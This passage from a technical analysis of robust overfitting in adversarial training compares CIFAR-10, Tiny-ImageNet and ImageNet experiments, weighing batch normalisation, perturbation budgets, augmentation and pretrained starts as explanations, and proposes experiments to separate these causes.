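|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 0.28 |
| 4 | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| 16 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| 64 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

With few examples, u sometimes exceeds 1.5 by chance, and the model then learns the correct weight of 1. With more data, u settles near its true mean of 1, which is too small to withstand the attack, so the model learns to ignore the input. Its loss on unaltered inputs rises from −0.32 towards zero. But ignoring the input is best under attack, and the loss there falls with every increase in data. In this example, more data therefore harms ordinary performance but not robustness.

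Min and colleagues found an intermediate case in a simulation that counts errors instead of using the faulty formula. With μ = σ = 1 and ε between 0.7 and 1, error on unaltered test inputs rose and then fell as the training set grew. The CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255 with different numbers of generated images shows no such rise in error. Final accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 82.6% without generated images to 90.6% with 500,000, and stayed around 91% with larger pools.

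## Why ImageNet results differ from CIFAR results

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, roughly 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10. If more data delays or prevents robust overfitting, models trained on ImageNet should show only mild overfitting, but the published results conflict. Rice and colleagues measured their largest declines on ImageNet, while a later group trained for up to 300 epochs and found the extra training improved robustness.

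### Continued training of released networks

For their ImageNet experiments, Rice and colleagues took two ResNet-50s that another group had already adversarially trained and released, and continued training them at a low learning rate instead of training networks from scratch.

| Perturbations | Robust test error, lowest → final | Rise, points | Clean test error, most robust checkpoint → final | Rise, points |
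|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% → 50.5% | 13.5 |
| ℓ2 | 63.0% → 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% → 63.2% | 23.1 |

The two networks had different training histories. According to its logs, the ℓ2 network had already trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least 10 at 0.01. Its robustness changed little until Rice and colleagues cut the rate to 0.001, and then its robustness collapsed. They could not find logs for the ℓ∞ network, so its earlier schedule and total number of epochs are unknown. Its learning rate was already down to 0.001, and its robustness declined gradually without any further cut.

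The ImageNet ℓ∞ results are very noisy. Robust test error had a standard deviation of 8.87 points over the last five epochs, compared with 0.41 in the CIFAR-10 reference run. By the estimate used for that run, noise this large could put the lowest of 50 readings about 20 points below the average of a flat curve, so noise could produce most of a 22.8-point gap.

The released checkpoint provides better evidence of a real decline in robustness. Its robust test error was 66.4% before the extra training, and the final average is 19 points higher. If the last five readings were independent, that average is uncertain by about 4 points, so the network did become much less robust. For the ℓ2 network, the standard deviation was 1.16 points, far too small to explain a rise of 31.8 points.

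The ImageNet results also differ in that clean error rose along with robust error, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell slightly. At its most robust checkpoint, the ℓ∞ network withstood the attack on 59% of the images it classified correctly without one. If that share had stayed the same, the loss of clean accuracy would have lowered robust accuracy by 8 points. The same calculation gives 14 points for the ℓ2 network. By this calculation, between a third and a half of the decline in robust accuracy corresponds to the loss of clean accuracy, and the rest is a loss of resistance to attack.

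Rice and colleagues classify both runs as robust overfitting, which implies that the training loss kept falling. But their tables list only test errors and omit the final robust training errors, which would show how closely the networks had fitted ImageNet.

### A possible source of the noise

Some of the variation may come from batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses to rescale its features. During training, each batch normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but during testing it uses running averages from earlier batches. If those averages don't match the features' actual mean and variance, test error can change even if the weights barely change.

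Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, adversarially trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet and found that the variances of some features still differed from their stored values at the end of training. When they used the stored values during the last ten epochs, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2%.

In another experiment, retraining only the batch-normalisation layers of a robust network for a few epochs on clean images raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%.

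This could help explain why the clean error of the continued ℓ∞ network had a standard deviation of 14.3 points over its last five epochs, even though a learning rate of 0.001 should have changed the weights very little. Recomputing the stored averages from training images before each test would show how much of the variation and of the decline comes from batch normalisation.

### The ℓ2 budget is probably 3

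The preprint by Rice and colleagues gives three different ℓ2 budgets for the ImageNet experiment: 76/255 in the results tables, 128/255 in the main text, and a radius of 3 (765/255) in the appendix's description of the attack.

The ImageNet attack settings fit only an ℓ2 budget of 765/255, or 3. The attack takes seven steps of size 0.5, so it can move up to 3.5 in total. With a budget of 76/255, or about 0.3, a single step would overshoot the limit, and with 128/255, or about 0.5, one step would use almost all of it. The "76" in the tables looks like 765 with its last digit missing, and 128/255 is the ℓ2 budget from the CIFAR and SVHN experiments.

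The size of the images also suggests that the budget was 3 rather than 76/255. At 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly, a budget of 3 lets an attacker change each value by about 2 levels out of 255, close to the 2.3 levels that 128/255 allows on CIFAR. A budget of 76/255 would allow only 0.2 levels. It would be surprising if an attack that weak raised robust error to 63% at the best checkpoint, nearly the same as the ℓ∞ attack did.

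By this measure, the ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are about equally strong, yet the best-to-final gap is 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 31.8 points on ImageNet. A stronger attack therefore probably doesn't explain the larger gap on ImageNet.

### Three hundred epochs with a different recipe

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested whether longer training still helps with newer networks. They used vision transformers (ViTs) and ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks that update the ResNet design. They included an "isotropic" ConvNeXt, which processes image patches as a ViT does but uses convolutions.

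Their recipe differs from the CIFAR-10 reference run in four main ways:

- Training starts from a network that has already learned to classify clean ImageNet images, instead of from random weights. This uses no extra images.
- Heavy augmentation changes the training images much more than crops and flips do. It combines random colour and geometric changes, erased patches, and two methods that mix pairs of images, MixUp and CutMix.
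- Most of the networks have a convolutional stem. A standard ViT or ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate patches in its first layer, while a convolutional stem reduces the image more gradually over several layers.
- The learning rate rises during a short warm-up, then falls along a cosine curve.

The networks were trained with a two-step attack at 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images. The table compares the final networks from short and long runs. The long runs lasted 300 epochs for the small networks and 250 for the two large ones, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B.

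| Network | ℓ∞ robust accuracy, 50 epochs → longer run | Gain, points | ℓ1 robust accuracy, 50 epochs → longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.5% → 48.6% | 2.1 | 14.9% → 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 47.5% → 49.5% | 2.0 | 24.6% → 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.5% → 44.2% | 5.7 | 17.7% → 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 42.1% → 45.9% | 3.8 | 28.9% → 27.9% |
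| ViT-S | 39.2% → 44.0% | 4.8 | 16.2% → 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 44.0% → 48.1% | 4.1 | 25.9% → 26.7% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 52.6% → 54.7% | 2.1 | 31.2% → 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 54.4% → 56.1% | 1.8 | 24.8% → 23.3% |

Longer training improved both ℓ∞ robustness and clean accuracy in all eight networks. A 2-point gain on 5,000 test images is only moderately convincing by itself, but gains in all eight networks are hard to attribute to chance.

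In their slides, Singh and colleagues conclude that the recipe scales "without overfitting" and list longer training among the benefits of the convolutional stem. The table doesn't support the idea that the stem makes longer training more effective, because the small networks without it gained 2.1, 5.7 and 4.8 points from longer training, slightly more than the same networks with it.

The results are less encouraging in the last column of the table, which shows robustness to ℓ1 attacks. These attacks limit the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values, and none of the networks had trained against them. Longer training reduced ℓ1 robustness in five of the eight networks, though one of those drops was only 0.1 points. Training for longer may make the networks specialise somewhat in the attack they train on.

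### What the final accuracies can rule out

The table compares runs by their final robust accuracy, so it does not show the gap between each run's best and final accuracy. For example, a 300-epoch run could have reached 51% at epoch 250 and fallen to 49.5% by the end. It would still look better than the 50-epoch run, even though early stopping would have helped.

However, a decline as large as the one on CIFAR-10 would probably have been visible. In Rice and colleagues' FGSM runs on CIFAR-10, final robust test error was 6.6 points higher after 200 epochs than after 50, so comparing only the final networks would have shown that the longer run was worse.

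Too little time at a low learning rate is also unlikely to explain why the ImageNet runs avoided robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting under gradual schedules began once the rate had fallen to between a quarter and a half of its starting value. Ignoring warm-up, a 300-epoch cosine schedule keeps the rate below half its peak for 150 epochs, including 100 below a quarter.

The number of passes over the data does not explain the result either. In the CIFAR-10 runs with moderate amounts of generated data, robust accuracy peaked after about 90 passes per image. Singh and colleagues trained on each ImageNet image 300 times, and the final networks were still better than after 50 passes. Heavy augmentation makes each pass different, though, so 300 such passes may lead to less memorisation than 90 with crops and flips.

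### Augmentation and the pretrained start

Augmentation is a plausible reason for the difference because it reduces robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. With a PreAct ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues measured a gap of 2.8 points with MixUp and 2.1 with cutout, at the best setting for each. The gap is nearly 8 points for the same kind of network without them. Singh and colleagues combined MixUp with several other methods, so the effect in their runs could be larger.

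Earlier work on ImageNet advised against heavy augmentation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports much better robustness with weak augmentation and suggests that adversarial training already provides enough regularisation. *RobustART* (2021), a robustness benchmark for ImageNet, reports that a ViT failed to converge under standard PGD training with heavy augmentation, apparently because the augmented images were too hard to fit.

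Starting from a pretrained network seems to resolve this disagreement. Singh and colleagues failed to train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation. When they started from a network trained on clean images, the same augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% after 50 epochs.

For ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt, heavy augmentation changed robust accuracy by less than half a point after 50 epochs. Both networks needed longer training to benefit from it, which suggests that they were still underfitting at 50 epochs. Longer training may have helped them for that reason, rather than because ImageNet is immune to robust overfitting.

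The experiments can't separate these effects, because the 300-epoch runs all combine the pretrained start with heavy augmentation. A 300-epoch run from the same start with only random crops would show whether ImageNet networks overfit without heavy augmentation making the images harder to memorise.

### Whether networks can fit ImageNet under attack

A network that cannot fit the perturbed training images can show little robust overfitting. Xie and Yuille suspected that ImageNet networks had this limitation and tested the idea by adding layers. They trained each ResNet for 110 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 35, 70 and 95, and measured its accuracy under a 2,000-step attack.

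| Layers | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 42.2% | 62.1% |
| 200 | 43.8% | 63.5% |
| 338 | 44.6% | 65.4% |
| 518 | 46.2% | 66.7% |
| 638 | 46.7% | 67.2% |

Xie and Yuille found that robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. Going from 152 to 338 layers improved it by 2.4 points, while the same increase in depth improved accuracy in ordinary training by only 0.5 points. They interpret this as possible underfitting of the perturbed images.

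Better results from a larger network do not prove that the smaller one underfit. On CIFAR-10, widening a network also lowers robust test error, even when the network fits the training images closely and overfits late in training. Xie and Yuille varied depth but not the number of epochs, so their results do not show whether longer training would have helped or hurt.

Their budget of 16/255 is also less severe than it sounds, because their attack is targeted and pushes each image towards one randomly chosen class out of 1,000. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any mistake, which is much easier. This helps explain how a ResNet-152 reached 42% accuracy at 16/255, while the best network of Singh and colleagues reached only 33% at 8/255 under AutoAttack.

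The number of parameters per training image is a rough measure of capacity. The Wide ResNet in the CIFAR-10 reference run has about 730. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 has about 20, ConvNeXt-T has 22 and ConvNeXt-B has 69. The ImageNet networks should therefore be much less able to memorise their training set, which is consistent with the lack of an obvious decline in Singh and colleagues' runs.

The same argument makes the collapse of the continued ResNet-50s harder to explain. They have about as few parameters per image as the small ConvNeXts and ViTs, which improved with longer training. Either a little memorisation does far more damage on ImageNet than on CIFAR, or something besides memorisation contributed to the collapse. The large rise in clean error and the possible problem with batch normalisation favour the second explanation, but the robust training error would be stronger evidence.

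### Tiny-ImageNet as a middle case

Tiny-ImageNet allows a better-controlled comparison with CIFAR. It has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, each reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Dong, Liu and Shang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on this dataset and on both CIFAR datasets, then tested the networks with AutoAttack. The last column gives the gap when they used the same settings for every dataset and trained on labels that combined the original label and the softened prediction of another robust network in equal parts.

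| Dataset | Training images per class | Robust accuracy, best → final | Gap, points | Gap as a share of best accuracy | Gap with softened labels, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 5.93 | 13% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 5.04 | 20% | 2.19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 500 | 17.20% → 15.40% | 1.80 | 10% | 0.68 |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by less than a third as many percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference arises because the best robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is lower to begin with. As a share of that best accuracy, the losses on the two datasets are close, and CIFAR-100 has the largest loss of the three.

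CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet both have 500 images per class, so that number cannot explain the difference between their results. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many images in total, but that is probably not enough to explain the difference. Doubling the CIFAR-10 training set with generated images reduced the gap by about a quarter, while the gap on Tiny-ImageNet is 64% smaller than on CIFAR-100. The two comparisons use different networks and losses, so this is only a rough check.

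Tiny-ImageNet may also be harder for a ResNet-18 to fit. It has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and four times as many pixels per image, and even the best checkpoint correctly classifies only about one in six attacked test images. Comparing the final robust training accuracy on each dataset would test this.

Softened labels reduced the gap by about 60% on all three datasets, which suggests that the declines have a similar cause. In Wang, Liu and Gao's experiments, robust test accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet began to fall when the learning rate dropped, as it did on CIFAR-100.

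From the most robust checkpoint to the end of training, clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and changed by no more than 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In the continued ImageNet runs, by contrast, it fell by 13.5 and 23.1 points.

### The confounders side by side

The table summarises the main differences between the ℓ∞ experiments. "Heavy augmentation" means methods such as MixUp and CutMix, beyond ordinary crops, flips and colour changes.

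| | CIFAR-10, reference run | Tiny-ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | ImageNet, continued ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXts and ViTs | ImageNet, deep ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 16/255, targeted |
| Training images | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |
| Images per class | 5,000 | 500 | about 1,280 | about 1,280 | about 1,280 |
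| Adversarial passes per image | 200 | 160 | unknown | 50 to 300 | 110 |
| Heavy augmentation | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Starting point | random weights | random weights | released robust network | network trained on clean images | random weights |
| Training images fitted under attack | almost fully possible for this architecture | unknown | unknown | unknown | possible underfitting |
| Result | 8.2-point gap under PGD | 1.8-point gap under AutoAttack | 22.8-point gap under PGD | final accuracy rises with longer training | final accuracy rises with depth |

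The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments differ in almost every row of the table, as well as in architecture and image resolution, so no pair of columns isolates the effect of the dataset.

The two ImageNet experiments at 4/255 are the most useful comparison. They share the dataset, the number of images per class and the training budget, so these can't explain why one network collapsed while the others improved. The remaining possible explanations are the architecture, the starting point, the augmentation, the learning-rate schedule and the strength of the training attack. The continued ResNet-50 trained against a five-step attack, while most of the ConvNeXts and ViTs trained against a two-step attack.

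The number of attack steps probably matters least. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T for 50 epochs with one step instead of two, its robust accuracy was only 1.1 points lower. Adding a third step in a 300-epoch run raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points.

The smaller perturbation budget may account for part of the improvement from CIFAR-10 to the ConvNeXt and ViT results on ImageNet, since robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is milder at 4/255 than at 8/255. But the same budget isn't necessarily equally difficult on both datasets. A larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, but also gives the network more detail to use. When Singh and colleagues enlarged the test images from 224 to 256 pixels on each side, the robust accuracy of their ConvNeXt-B at 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%.

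Their ImageNet experiments at 8/255 are too short to establish how the perturbation budget affects robust overfitting. They took networks already trained at 4/255 and trained them for another 25 epochs at 8/255. For ConvNeXt-B, this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 30.4% to 33.2%. Even on CIFAR-10, robust overfitting would usually not appear after so few epochs.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

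The clearest conflict is that robust accuracy collapsed in the ResNet-50s but was still good in the ConvNeXts after 300 epochs. Training a finished ConvNeXt further at a fixed low learning rate, with and without heavy augmentation, would help explain the difference. If robust accuracy collapsed in both runs, the ConvNeXts' good results would depend on when the schedule ended. If it fell only in the run without heavy augmentation, augmentation would be the main protection. If it stayed level in both runs, the collapse would be more likely to depend on the ResNet-50s themselves, including their batch normalisation.

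Training the same ResNet-50 on 50, 500 and 1,280 ImageNet images per class, with the same budget and augmentation, would show the effect of dataset size while keeping the resolution and kind of image fixed. The smallest set would have 50,000 images, as many as CIFAR-10. Recording robust training error in each run, as well as best and final robust test error, would help distinguish underfitting from resistance to overfitting.

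The effect of starting from a pretrained network could also be tested on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-T that was already robust on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, reaching 56.0% robust accuracy. Repeating this for 200 epochs with crops and flips, and testing every checkpoint, would show whether a network that has learned robust features from a large dataset still loses robustness during long training on a small one.
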